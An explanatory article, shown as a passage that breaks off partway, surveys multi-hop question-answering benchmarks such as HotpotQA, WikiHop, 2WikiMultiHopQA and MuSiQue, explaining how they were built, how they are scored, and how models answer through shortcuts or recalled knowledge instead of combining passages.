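# Multi-hop question answering as a test of whether models can combine information spread across documents

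## What is a multi-hop question, and how were the first benchmarks built?

A multi-hop question is one that a model must answer by combining facts from different places in the text it is given. One place supplies a name or a date, and another supplies the needed fact about it. Researchers started to build large collections of such questions around 2017, because models had learned to do well on the reading tests of the time by finding one sentence that resembled the question. The new benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with reference answers) were meant to test whether a model combines what it reads.

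*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the best known of these benchmarks, illustrates the task with a question asking for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The question comes with two Wikipedia paragraphs. From the one on Mother Love Bone, a reader learns that the front man, Andrew Wood, died days before the album's planned release. The other is about *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the band Malfunkshun, and it identifies Wood as that band's lead singer, so the answer is Malfunkshun.

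A *hop* is one step on this route, which finds a fact needed for a later step or for the answer. Here the first hop leads from "Apple" to Andrew Wood, and the next from Wood to Malfunkshun. Wood is the *bridge entity*, the person, place or thing that is found in the first hop and is the subject of the next, and his name does not appear in the question. A *passage* is a short stretch of text, usually a paragraph, that the model receives as possible evidence. A *supporting fact* is a sentence or passage that the benchmark's makers marked as needed for the answer. Five of the eight sentences in this example are marked, one of them mainly because the sentence after it, about the death, gives only the surname "Wood" and does not make clear which Wood is meant. Benchmarks usually also include some *distractors*, which are passages that look relevant but do not support the answer.

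### What integration means

Earlier reading tests were modeled on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which *SQuAD* (2016) introduced with more than 100,000 questions, each about a single Wikipedia paragraph. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) drew 50 of these questions at random and counted the sentences a person needs to answer each. One question had no answer in its paragraph, and 92% of the others needed only one sentence. Min and colleagues then trained a model on only the sentence that contained the answer, and it scored slightly higher than the same model with the whole paragraph (85.1 against 83.1 on F1, a score explained below). Even in TriviaQA, whose documents average 488 sentences, one or two sentences were enough for 95% of the answerable questions in a similar sample.

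A model can pass a test like that by searching well. Integration also requires that what the model reads in one passage change what it looks for, or what it concludes, in another. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a later and stricter benchmark, treats a question as a graph in which each step is a point and an arrow runs from a step to any step that needs its result. The paper requires that a model be unable to perform a step correctly without the results of all the steps that feed into it.

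*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) defines a question as multi-hop, relative to a set of passages, if some subset of more than one passage together entails the answer. Each step in an ordered chain through that subset is a hop. The requirement of more than one passage is meant to exclude questions that a single passage can answer, but it doesn't exclude them. If one passage entails the answer, then that passage plus any other also entails it, so a SQuAD question with an extra paragraph attached would count as multi-hop. The definition also needs to require that no smaller subset entails the answer.

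Mavi and colleagues include a practical version of this problem in their list of the difficulties of making a dataset. A question about who was US president in the year World War II began seems to need two hops, one to find the year and one to find the president. But a third passage may mention that Roosevelt was president at the start of the war, and then one hop is enough. HotpotQA's showcase example has the same weakness. Its *Return to Olympus* paragraph mentions both that Wood was later in Mother Love Bone and that he died in 1990, so a reader could make a very good guess from that paragraph alone. Any route to the right answer that skips one or more of the intended hops is a *shortcut*, and a large share of HotpotQA questions turned out to have one.

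### The shapes of questions

Four shapes cover most of what the benchmarks contain. The first three examples come from HotpotQA and the last from MuSiQue.

| Shape | What the question asks for | What the passages supply | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | The team of the most valuable player at the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament | Buddy Hield won the award; Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings | Sacramento Kings |
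| Comparison | Whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members | Three names in one passage, three in the other | Yes |
| Intersection | The former Pittsburgh Pirates player with the nickname "The Cobra" | A list of Pirates players that includes Dave Parker; Parker's nickname | Dave Parker |
| Branching graph | The year in which the company behind the word "McDonaldization" first opened in the country that contains Horndean | The word comes from McDonald's; Horndean is in England; McDonald's reached England in 1974 | 1974 |

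Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions from HotpotQA's development and test sets by hand and found 42 chains, 27 comparisons and 15 intersections. In 6 more, the model has to infer a property of one thing from its link to another. For example, a Marine Corps unit is based at an air station in Havelock, so the unit is in Havelock. Of the other ten, two needed more than two supporting facts in some other way, six needed only one of the two paragraphs, and two had no answer. HotpotQA's workers wrote each question from a pair of paragraphs, so it lacks questions with branching graphs, which need at least three hops. Those appear in MuSiQue, whose questions have two to four hops.

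The shapes differ in how much integration they force. In a chain the order matters, because nobody can look up Hield's team before finding out that the player is Hield. A comparison has no order, so a model can read the two passages separately and compare the results at the end. An intersection forces even less integration, because it needs both passages only if several people satisfy each condition. If just one man in the supplied text has the nickname "The Cobra", his passage gives the answer without any list of Pirates players. HotpotQA's numbers are consistent with this. Intersections made up 32% of the training questions that a 2018 model could already answer with confidence, but 15% of the harder questions in the development set.

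### Where the passages come from, and how scoring works

In the *fixed-context* setting, the model receives the question along with passages that are certain to contain the evidence. HotpotQA's version supplies the two *gold* paragraphs that the question's writer worked from and eight distractors. In *open retrieval*, the model has to find the passages itself. HotpotQA's version has it search the first paragraph of every article in English Wikipedia, more than five million in all. Mavi and colleagues note that a preliminary search turns the open task into the fixed one. Yang and colleagues did this for their baseline, a neural network that read the ten paragraphs a keyword search ranked highest.

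When that baseline moved from fixed passages to open retrieval, its F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on questions that workers had written around a bridge entity, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually contains both names, so a keyword search can find both pages, whereas a bridge question omits the name needed for the second search. Open-retrieval scores therefore depend on both search and reading. Fixed passages come closer to isolating integration, although the model still has to tell the gold paragraphs from the distractors.

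Two scores for the answer itself go back to the SQuAD paper. *Exact match* is the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word, after removal of punctuation and of the articles "a", "an" and "the". *F1* gives credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, and

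F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough", exact match is 0. After "the" is dropped, the reference has four words and the answer has two, both correct, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the best F1 counts, and the benchmark score is the average over questions. Human answers on SQuAD's test set scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, and most of the mismatches came from including or omitting optional words rather than from disagreement about the answer.

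HotpotQA also scores the evidence. A model has to output the sentences it takes to be supporting facts, and a joint score multiplies answer precision by evidence precision and answer recall by evidence recall, then computes F1 from the two products. A perfect answer with half of the right sentences and no wrong ones gets 67 out of 100. The 2018 baseline reached 58.3 on answers and 40.9 on the joint score, while crowd workers on a sample of 1,000 questions reached 91.4 and 82.6. The joint score improves on answer-only scoring, but it shows only that a model can point to the right sentences, because a model could pick out both relevant paragraphs by topic without using one to find the other.

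### Deriving questions from a database

WikiHop, a benchmark released a year before HotpotQA, uses queries generated from database facts instead of written questions. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, took the facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). Deleting the object turns the fact into a query with a known answer. They then removed every query whose answer is stated explicitly in the Wikipedia article on the subject. For example, the first paragraph on the Hanging Gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea but no country.

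A program collects the passages by following links between articles. It starts with the article on the subject, moves on to articles about things mentioned there, and continues until it has a chain of at most three documents. Whenever it reaches something of the right type, here any country, it adds that to a list of candidate answers. The articles along the way become the passages, and if the program never reaches the true answer, it discards the query. It also follows paths to wrong candidates. The article on the Arabian Sea leads to Pakistan, Iran and Somalia as well as India, so a model that simply looks for a country will find several, and it has to work out that the gardens are in Mumbai and Mumbai is in India.

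Nobody has to write the queries, so the method takes little labor, and it produced 527,773 training queries. Many of them were bad tests. For the relation "country", most answers were the United States, so Welbl and colleagues capped each answer at 0.1% of the dataset and left out articles about the United States. A subtler problem was that certain articles predicted the answer whatever the query. If the article on London was among the passages, the answer was probably the United Kingdom. A program that ignored the query and used only these co-occurrences got 74.6% right. Welbl and colleagues discarded every query with a document and answer that had occurred together more than 20 times. The program's accuracy fell to 36.7%, and the training set shrank by 92% to 43,738 queries. With the development and test sets, WikiHop has 51,318 queries.

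Even after this filtering, always choosing the most frequent answer for the relation scored 38.8%, not far below the 42.9% of the better of two neural readers. When Welbl and colleagues replaced the candidate names with random placeholders, the frequency method fell to 12.0%, about the level of chance, and the neural reader rose to 54.5%.

The labels were a further weakness, because they came from the database and no person checked that the passages supported them. This is called *distant supervision*. When Welbl and colleagues read 100 queries themselves, the answer followed from several documents, uniquely or as the likely reading, in only 45. More than one candidate fitted in 26, a single document was enough in 9, and in the other 20 the passages did not support the answer or Wikipedia and Wikidata disagreed. Because so few queries worked as intended, they also had crowd workers validate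 part of the test set. The same method, with research abstracts in place of Wikipedia, produced MedHop, a set of 2,508 queries about drug interactions. It is small, but it shows a practical use for multi-hop models, since the evidence that two drugs interact may be spread across publications that no one has read together.

### Asking people to write the questions

Yang and colleagues objected that questions from a database inherit its fixed list of relations, and that gaps in the database let some of them through even though one sentence answers them. They wanted questions in people's own words. Their pilot studies showed that handing crowd workers an arbitrary set of paragraphs does not work, since most sets allow no sensible multi-hop question. HotpotQA therefore chooses the paragraphs with some care before anyone writes. The steps were these:

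1. Yang and colleagues extracted the hyperlinks from the first paragraph of every article in English Wikipedia, using a copy from October 2017. They built a graph with an arrow from one article to another wherever the first paragraph of one links to the other.
2. They restricted the linked-to pages by hand. Many articles link to countries without having much in common with them, and workers struggle to ask anything interesting about a technical topic such as the internet protocol IPv4. The researchers kept 591 categories of pages that tended to produce good questions and sampled linked pairs from those.
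3. For comparisons they compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and drew two entries from the same list. About a quarter of the draws went to comparisons. Some of these had to be yes/no questions, for a good reason. Anyone who asks which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK can get the answer from the Iron Maiden article alone. Asking whether the two bands come from the same country forces a look at both.
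4. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read the two paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, gave the answer and marked the supporting facts.
5. The researchers then sorted the questions by difficulty. They checked samples from the most productive workers and moved the output of those who mostly wrote single-paragraph questions, 18,089 examples in all, into an "easy" training set. They trained models on the rest and also set aside as training data the 56,814 questions that the models answered correctly with high confidence. Development and test questions came only from what was left.
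6. For each question in the fixed-context setting, a search program fetched eight distractors from Wikipedia, with the question itself as the search text. It ranked paragraphs by how many words and pairs of neighbouring words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare ones. A shuffle then mixed the eight with the two gold paragraphs.

The result was 112,779 examples. Their wording is far more varied than anything a database yields, and the sentence-level supporting facts were new.

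The researchers chose which two paragraphs a worker saw, but not how the worker used them. In the Malfunkshun question, the link between the paragraphs was presumably Mother Love Bone, since the album's paragraph mentions that band and Mother Love Bone's paragraph never mentions the album. The worker instead put Mother Love Bone into the question and made Andrew Wood the bridge. The question is good, but no part of the procedure checked that it needed both paragraphs. The 18,089 "easy" examples, 16% of the total, give an idea of how often workers wrote questions that needed only one. When the researchers read the harder questions themselves, they still found that 6 in 100 needed only one paragraph.

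The distractors are also weaker than WikiHop's. A search on the words of the question finds paragraphs that resemble the question, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them contains a rival answer of the right type. WikiHop's method of following links was designed to guarantee this.

### Generating questions from templates

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which again drew its facts from Wikidata but kept HotpotQA's format of a question in ordinary English with ten passages. A program writes four types of question by filling the blanks in template sentences with facts from the database. A comparison question compares two things on one property. A compositional question follows a chain of facts, such as who founded the company that distributed a certain film. An inference question also runs through a bridge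 entity, but a logical rule first merges the two relations into one. For example, if a person's mother is B and B's father is C, then C is the person's maternal grandfather, and the question can ask for the grandfather even though neither passage contains the word. The dataset uses 28 such rules. A bridge-comparison question follows a chain for each of two things and compares the results, such as which of two films has the older director. It needs four gold passages, while the other types need two.

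Because a program generates these questions, it can also check them. 2WikiMultiHopQA discarded any question whose answer already appeared in the first passage of the chain, a check that HotpotQA lacked. It also released the chain of database facts behind each question, so researchers can compare a model's intermediate steps with the intended ones. The method also scales to large datasets, and 2WikiMultiHopQA has 192,606 questions.

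Questions generated from a limited stock of templates and rules repeat the same phrasing, and a model can learn the patterns. Trivedi and colleagues blame the small set of hand-written rules for making the dataset easy for large language models. Its creators also found that Wikipedia and Wikidata disagreed on 8 of 100 sampled questions, the same rate that Welbl and colleagues had found in WikiHop three years earlier. Errors at this rate do not ruin a benchmark, but they make differences of a point or two near the top of the scale hard to interpret.

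### Answers from memory

HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are still regularly used. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) tests its methods on these two and MuSiQue as the three standard benchmarks. All three are built from Wikipedia, which language models also commonly train on, so a model may answer from *recalled knowledge*, the facts it learned in training, rather than from the supplied text. Prior knowledge was a minor concern when the comparison was with human performance. The annotator who worked through 100 WikiHop queries knew the answer to 9 of them before reading anything.

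Language models can answer many multi-hop questions without seeing the passages. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the passages, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still reached an exact match of 41% on HotpotQA, 35% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27% on MuSiQue. Some of this is luck. Many comparison questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets half of those right, and if comparisons make up a quarter of HotpotQA, guessing could supply ten points or more. MuSiQue's questions are all chains and branching graphs, which leave much less room for lucky guesses, and this may partly explain its lower figure. Fang and colleagues attribute the lower figure instead to MuSiQue's later release and the tighter connection between its questions and their passages.

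Stronger models also answer more questions from memory. In *Hi-Q* (2026), a study of search methods for multi-hop questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the exact answer to 13.1% of MuSiQue questions without any passages, and GPT-5 to 25.0%. Models have become considerably stronger since GPT-5, so the figure is probably higher today. *Hi-Q* also found that when GPT-5 broke a question into smaller searches, it frequently filled in bridge entities that no search had returned. A test without passages misses this, because it counts only the questions whose final answer the model can produce from memory. A model that remembers the bridge entity and looks up one fact about it in the supplied text can answer correctly with one hop of reading, where the question was meant to require two.

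## Can the questions be answered without connecting the passages?

A large share of HotpotQA questions can be answered without connecting the passages, even by a model with no memory of Wikipedia. One question is about the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala. A reader is meant to learn from the reserve's paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, pygmy chimpanzee, in the bonobo's paragraph. The other eight paragraphs are distractors from a keyword search, and because the question contains the words "Réserve Naturelle", nearly all of them describe nature reserves and small islands. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it without finding out what the reserve protects.

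### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested how well a model can answer the questions without connecting paragraphs. Their model runs BERT, a language model from 2018, on the question and each of the ten paragraphs separately, so nothing in one paragraph affects how it processes another. Each run produces a candidate answer (a stretch of the paragraph, "yes" or "no") and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The model then outputs the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

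This model scored 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's development set with the fixed passages. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76, and HotpotQA's own baseline scored 58.99. The leaderboard uses a hidden test set, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but this matters little because the baseline's scores on the two sets were within a point of each other.

A cruder test cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, so the bonobo question became "What is the former name". The same model still scored 52.13.

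People can also often answer bridge questions without connecting the passages. Min and colleagues gave 200 of these questions to graduate students in natural language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. A different group saw nine, without the gold paragraph that leads to the answer paragraph, and scored 82.06. Some of the second group's score may come from what the students already knew, which the study did not measure. But a drop of only five points suggests that many of these questions don't require both paragraphs.

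### What lets a reader skip a hop

To find out why, Min and colleagues went through 100 bridge questions by hand, each with its ten paragraphs, and set aside four with wrong or ambiguous answers.

Only 27 of the questions needed several hops. One of these asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. The distractor passages mention several universities, so a reader has to find out which was Hefferline's. Even here, a model that guesses among two or three cities will sometimes be right.

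In 35 of the questions, the distractors were too weak. One example is the question about the bonobo. Another asks what government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the question can be answered without identifying who was in the film. With all of Wikipedia as context, the film would matter, because many actresses have held office.

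Another 26 questions had redundant evidence. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an American industrialist who became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so a reader can identify him without the rest of the description. Different distractors would not fix this, because the redundancy is in the question itself.

The last 8 were never multi-hop at all. One sentence is enough to answer when Poison's album "Shut Up, Make Love" was released.

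Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, independently did a similar count and found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. Their example asks what the football statistics body IFFHS voted the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. A reader can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by searching for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without learning who the father is.

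Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. Min and colleagues sorted them with a program and found that 45% always need both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The single-paragraph model scored 54.46 F1 on these, about what guessing between two options gives. For another 36%, whether the second paragraph is needed depends on the facts. If the question is whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines, and *Hot Rod* turns out not to be one, the second paragraph is unnecessary. The model scored 56.16 on this group. It scored 70.54 on the 17% that one paragraph is always enough to answer, such as which of two writers was from England.

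Chen and Durrett (2019) found the same weakness with a different method in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*. Their model scores every sentence separately and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of WikiHop queries, where a random pick succeeds about 6% of the time. On SQuAD, which has few multi-hop questions, the figure was 88.0%. One HotpotQA question asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The question is meant to require identifying the company as the Oberoi Group first, but the sentence that places the company's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that this step is unnecessary. Chen and Durrett concede that finding the sentence can be easier than finding the answer, since some sentences contain several plausible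 answers, but such questions are a minority in HotpotQA.

WikiHop's lists of candidate answers can also let a model answer without reading the passages. If a query asks for a person's employer, for instance, only one candidate may be an organisation. A model that saw only the query and the candidates chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while the best published system that Chen and Durrett cite had 64.8%. Turning HotpotQA into a ten-way multiple-choice test created the same problem. The model without passages got 68.0%, and two models that read them got 68.8% and 70.0%. The wrong options were chosen at random, which made this version easier than a carefully built one would be.

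### Harder distractors

If weak distractors are the problem in 35 of 100 bridge questions, better distractors should fix those questions. To test this, Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest for each question, ran their single-paragraph model on all of them, and kept the eight that the model rated most likely to contain an answer. Fewer than 10% of the new distractors overlapped with the old ones. In a second version, they first restricted the 50 to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as people.

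| Distractors in the test | F1 after training on the original distractors | F1 after training on the new distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Chosen to fool the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Chosen to fool the model, same type as gold | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The score fell by 20 points, and retraining recovered most of the loss. The retrained model still reads one paragraph at a time, so it cannot have learned to connect them. It must have learned some other difference between the gold paragraphs and the new distractors. Min and colleagues suspect that keyword search is a poor way to find paragraphs that compete with the gold ones. Adding more retrieved paragraphs doesn't solve this either, since the model still scored 53.12 when given 500 of them plus the two gold ones.

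Jiang and Bansal generated their distractors with a program instead. It copied the paragraph that contains the answer, changed the answer, and changed the title so that the copy no longer fitted the question. One question asks where a singer's former employer has its headquarters. The employer is Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai, and the program made up a "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" based in Delhi. The HotpotQA baseline's exact-match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67, and retraining brought it back to 37.65. This recovery is harder to interpret than Min's, because the baseline reads all the paragraphs together and may have learned to connect them to some degree.

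### Disconnected reasoning

A model that reads paragraphs separately shows how much of the score is available without connecting anything. It does not show whether models that *can* connect paragraphs do so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), some of whom went on to build MuSiQue, proposed a way to measure this for any model in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*

Their term for the failure is *disconnected reasoning*, which means reaching the right answer by treating the supporting facts separately, without using one to find another. The formal version starts from a question Q, a context C and the set S of supporting facts within C. Split S into two non-empty sets, X and Y, that share no facts. Then run the model twice:

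- on Q and C without Y, which gives an answer a₁ with confidence s(a₁);
- on Q and C without X, which gives an answer a₂ with confidence s(a₂).

The test splits the set of supporting facts, S, into two parts, runs the model once without each part, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If that answer is correct for at least one way of splitting S, the model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning on that question. Trivedi and colleagues call picking the more confident answer a trivial combination, because it involves no reasoning about how the facts fit together.

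One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to 1947. A model that connects them finds the year in the first and looks for the same year in the second. Without the Cold War fact, a model can still answer "India" with confidence if India is the only country in the passages with a date of independence. Without the India fact, it has no good candidate and gives a low-confidence answer. Choosing the more confident of the two answers gives "India", which is correct, without using the year 1947.

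Two supporting facts can be split into two groups in only one way. With n facts there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, so a three-hop question has three possible splits and a four-hop question has seven. A test has to try all of them, because a model may properly connect two facts but not the third.

To measure this, Trivedi and colleagues ran each model on the original questions and on the split versions, and took the lower of the two scores for every question. They attributed the average of these lower scores to disconnected reasoning and the rest of the model's score to combining facts. They tested XLNet, a 2019 language model that reads all ten paragraphs together. Of its 71.9 F1 points on answers, 17.5 came from combining facts. The older HotpotQA baseline, in a new implementation, scored 60.2 points in total but got about as many as XLNet from combining facts. Nearly all the improvement from the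 baseline to XLNet was therefore in disconnected reasoning.

An XLNet that processes one paragraph at a time served as a check, and its scores on the original and split questions were nearly identical. This is expected, because deleting a paragraph doesn't change how such a model scores the others. The answer that scores highest with all ten paragraphs therefore also scores highest when the two runs are combined.

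The 17.5 is still an estimate. When an answer survives the split, the model didn't need to connect the facts, but it may have done so anyway when it had them all. Lucky guesses on yes/no questions can also survive. Trivedi and colleagues point out that the probe also penalises a model that already knows one of the facts and correctly connects it to the other. For example, a model that remembers the Cold War began in 1947 can look for that year in the passages and still count as disconnected. This bias was a smaller problem for XLNet than it is for models that can answer a quarter or more of a benchmark from memory.

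The same method can test the dataset. XLNet, trained on the split questions so that it could learn whatever shortcuts they offer, reached 59.8 F1 on answers and 91.2 on picking out the two supporting paragraphs. HotpotQA's evidence score was meant to catch models that guess the answer, but a model can score even higher on it than on answers without connecting the paragraphs.

### Asking whether the evidence is enough

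Someone who reads only the bonobo paragraph can guess "pygmy chimpanzee", but should recognize that the paragraph doesn't link bonobos to the Lomako reserve. Trivedi and colleagues built a test of whether models recognize such gaps. For a question with two supporting facts, the model receives three versions of the context. One lacks the first supporting fact, and another lacks the second. The third has both but lacks a randomly chosen distractor, so that all three are equally long. The model has to label each version as sufficient or insufficient, and answer the question from the sufficient one. It scores zero on the question if it mislabels any version, so a model that always gives the same label scores zero on every question.

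In the Cold War example, the passages also mention another war, which began in 1950. If the fact about the Cold War is removed, a model that treats the facts separately picks the 1950 war as the next best match and labels the evidence sufficient. A model can detect that a fact is missing only by comparing the years.

The transformed HotpotQA was harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. XLNet's best score by that method fell from 59.8 to 40.7, and the version that reads one paragraph at a time dropped from 67.4 to 44.1 on the test itself. Because three labels per question might make any test harder, Trivedi and colleagues also scored the model on three copies of each question, each missing a different distractor, and its score barely fell.

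But 40.7 is still high. A model can learn to check separately for a passage on the start of the Cold War and one on a country's independence, and call the evidence sufficient if it finds both.

The labels could also be wrong if a distractor repeats the deleted fact. One question asks which genre both Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie sing, and a distractor about one of Diffie's songs calls him a country artist. Crowd workers found such a substitute in only 2 of 115 questions. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that this would lower a human's exact match by about 6 points, while XLNet's fell by about 18. Two is surprisingly few, given that Min and colleagues judged 34 in 100 bridge questions answerable from one paragraph whatever the distractors. Part of the gap may be because the crowd workers were stricter. A reader can answer from the paragraph that names the founder of Kaiser Ventures, but perhaps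 can't confirm from it that he was the father of modern shipbuilding. Strictness can't explain questions like the one about Poison's album, so some "insufficient" labels are probably wrong.

The way the insufficient versions are made can also give them away. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) made theirs from HotpotQA by swapping a gold paragraph for a distractor. For each set of passages, they then computed the lowest share of the question's important words found in any single passage. This measure alone identified the sufficient set in 94% of pairs, because a distractor usually shares fewer words with the question than the paragraph it replaces. Adding the same 20 passages to both sets reduced this to 51%, about chance. A classifier that saw the passages but not the question still reached 74%. The ten-paragraph contexts of 2020 probably make word overlap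 less useful as a shortcut, but sufficiency tests should be checked for shortcuts as carefully as the tests they are meant to fix.

### Why newer models do not remove the flaw

The scores of BERT, XLNet and the HotpotQA baseline date from 2019 and 2020, when researchers trained models on HotpotQA's own questions, and they don't show how a current model would score. The counts of skippable hops don't depend on the model, because they describe the questions and their paragraphs, which haven't changed since 2018. For example, the Corliss Archer question needs one hop with its present ten paragraphs, but it would need two if they included another actress with a government post.

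Jiang and Bansal attribute the problem to the distractors being added after the questions were written. The question writers therefore could not check whether a question would still require both gold paragraphs in the context a model would receive.

Newer models still find these shortcuts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023 that its makers had not specifically trained on HotpotQA. It scored 68.7 F1 on the original questions and 44.2 after the researchers removed the gold paragraph containing the bridge. The drop is only a rough measure of the effect, because the two samples differ in size and some of the 44.2 may reflect recalled knowledge. Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, however, did not lower Llama's score, which was 50.3 before and 51.7 after, so it was not simply matching words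 as the older models had been.

Bhuiya and colleagues also used questions that people had split into their two steps. Llama got at least one step wrong in about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly. For the models from 2019 and 2020, the figure was close to half. So Llama still relied on shortcuts, but less than the older models did.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on search systems, calls a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. This definition depends only on the question and the context, not on the model or the reference answer. The strongest models of 2024 still correctly answered 35–62% of questions whose context was insufficient, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the context supported it. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training,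 and the rest to factors such as a 50% chance of guessing yes/no questions correctly and passages that fill gaps in the model's partial knowledge.

Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions. These models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may well do better.

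Some researchers now consider HotpotQA a poor test for current models. *GRASP* (2026), which introduces a method for searching a graph of facts, describes the benchmark as nearly solved and attributes this to the shortcuts found in 2019 and to answers that models remember. An audit with models from 2026 supports this view. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took HotpotQA questions that the models had answered correctly and deleted the evidence for one hop. The models then failed only 16.6% of the time.

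## How can a question be built so that no step can be skipped?

Harder distractors and sufficiency tests repair existing questions. In the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues instead worked out what properties a question needs so that skipping a step doesn't help a model answer it, then built new questions with those properties.

### When skipping pays

Suppose a model performs any single hop correctly with probability p, and its errors on different hops are independent. If it follows every step of a k-hop question, it must get all k hops right, so it answers correctly with probability at most p^k. If it instead ignores the earlier hops and tries the last one directly, it succeeds with some probability r. This r is at most p, because the model has less information for that step than it should, but it doesn't depend on the number of hops.

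Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.9 and succeeds by jumping to the last step with probability r = 0.7. Following every step succeeds 81% of the time on two hops, 73% on three and 65.6% on four, so the jump is more accurate only on the four-hop questions. Adding hops therefore doesn't by itself make a test of integration stricter, because skipping to an easy last step becomes more advantageous as the question gets longer. For a weaker model with p = 0.8 and the same r, the jump is already more accurate on two-hop questions, where following both steps succeeds only 64% of the time.

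Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted r to be far below p, and also below p^k, so that working through every step would succeed more often than jumping to the answer, however many steps the question has. Even then, a model could jump whenever it fails to find a bridge entity, so it is worth making r as low as possible.

### The MuSiQue condition

Usually, r is high because the last step contains enough detail to be answered on its own. One HotpotQA question asks, in effect, for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut first. But the passages mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find the title without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Trivedi and colleagues contrast this with a question whose passages mention three people best known for a novel, so the reader has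 to know which author the question means.

A multi-hop question can be treated as a set of single-hop sub-questions q₁, q₂, ..., qₙ with answers a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ. An arrow runs from qⱼ to qᵢ if qᵢ mentions the answer aⱼ. *Masking* aⱼ means deleting that mention. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" consists of "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Masking "Sam Nujoma" turns the second sub-question into "Who succeeded ___?".

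Let C be the passages and M a strong question-answering model trained on questions of this kind. A question meets the MuSiQue condition if

- M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked, C) ≠ aᵢ for every arrow from qⱼ to qᵢ, and
- M(qᵢ, no passages) ≠ aᵢ for every sub-question qᵢ.

The first line requires M to fail on a step when the result of an earlier step is missing. The second requires M to fail on every step when it is given only the question, which rules out answers from memory.

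Whether a question meets the condition also depends on M. One model may fail a question that a better model can answer through a shortcut or a larger model can answer from memory. Trivedi and colleagues used Longformer-Large, a 2020 model designed for long texts, as M.

### Finding single-hop questions that fit together

The single-hop questions came from five existing collections based on Wikipedia text, including SQuAD. Each item has a question, a paragraph and an answer.

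Small error rates matter more here than in an ordinary test. If 5% of single-hop questions are faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions will contain at least one faulty step. Trivedi and colleagues ran five large models on every single-hop question and dropped the questions for which no model produced a single correct word, since these were likely to be annotation errors. This probably also removed some sound but very hard questions, but the difficulty was meant to come from connecting the steps. They also dropped paragraphs shorter than 20 words or longer than 300.

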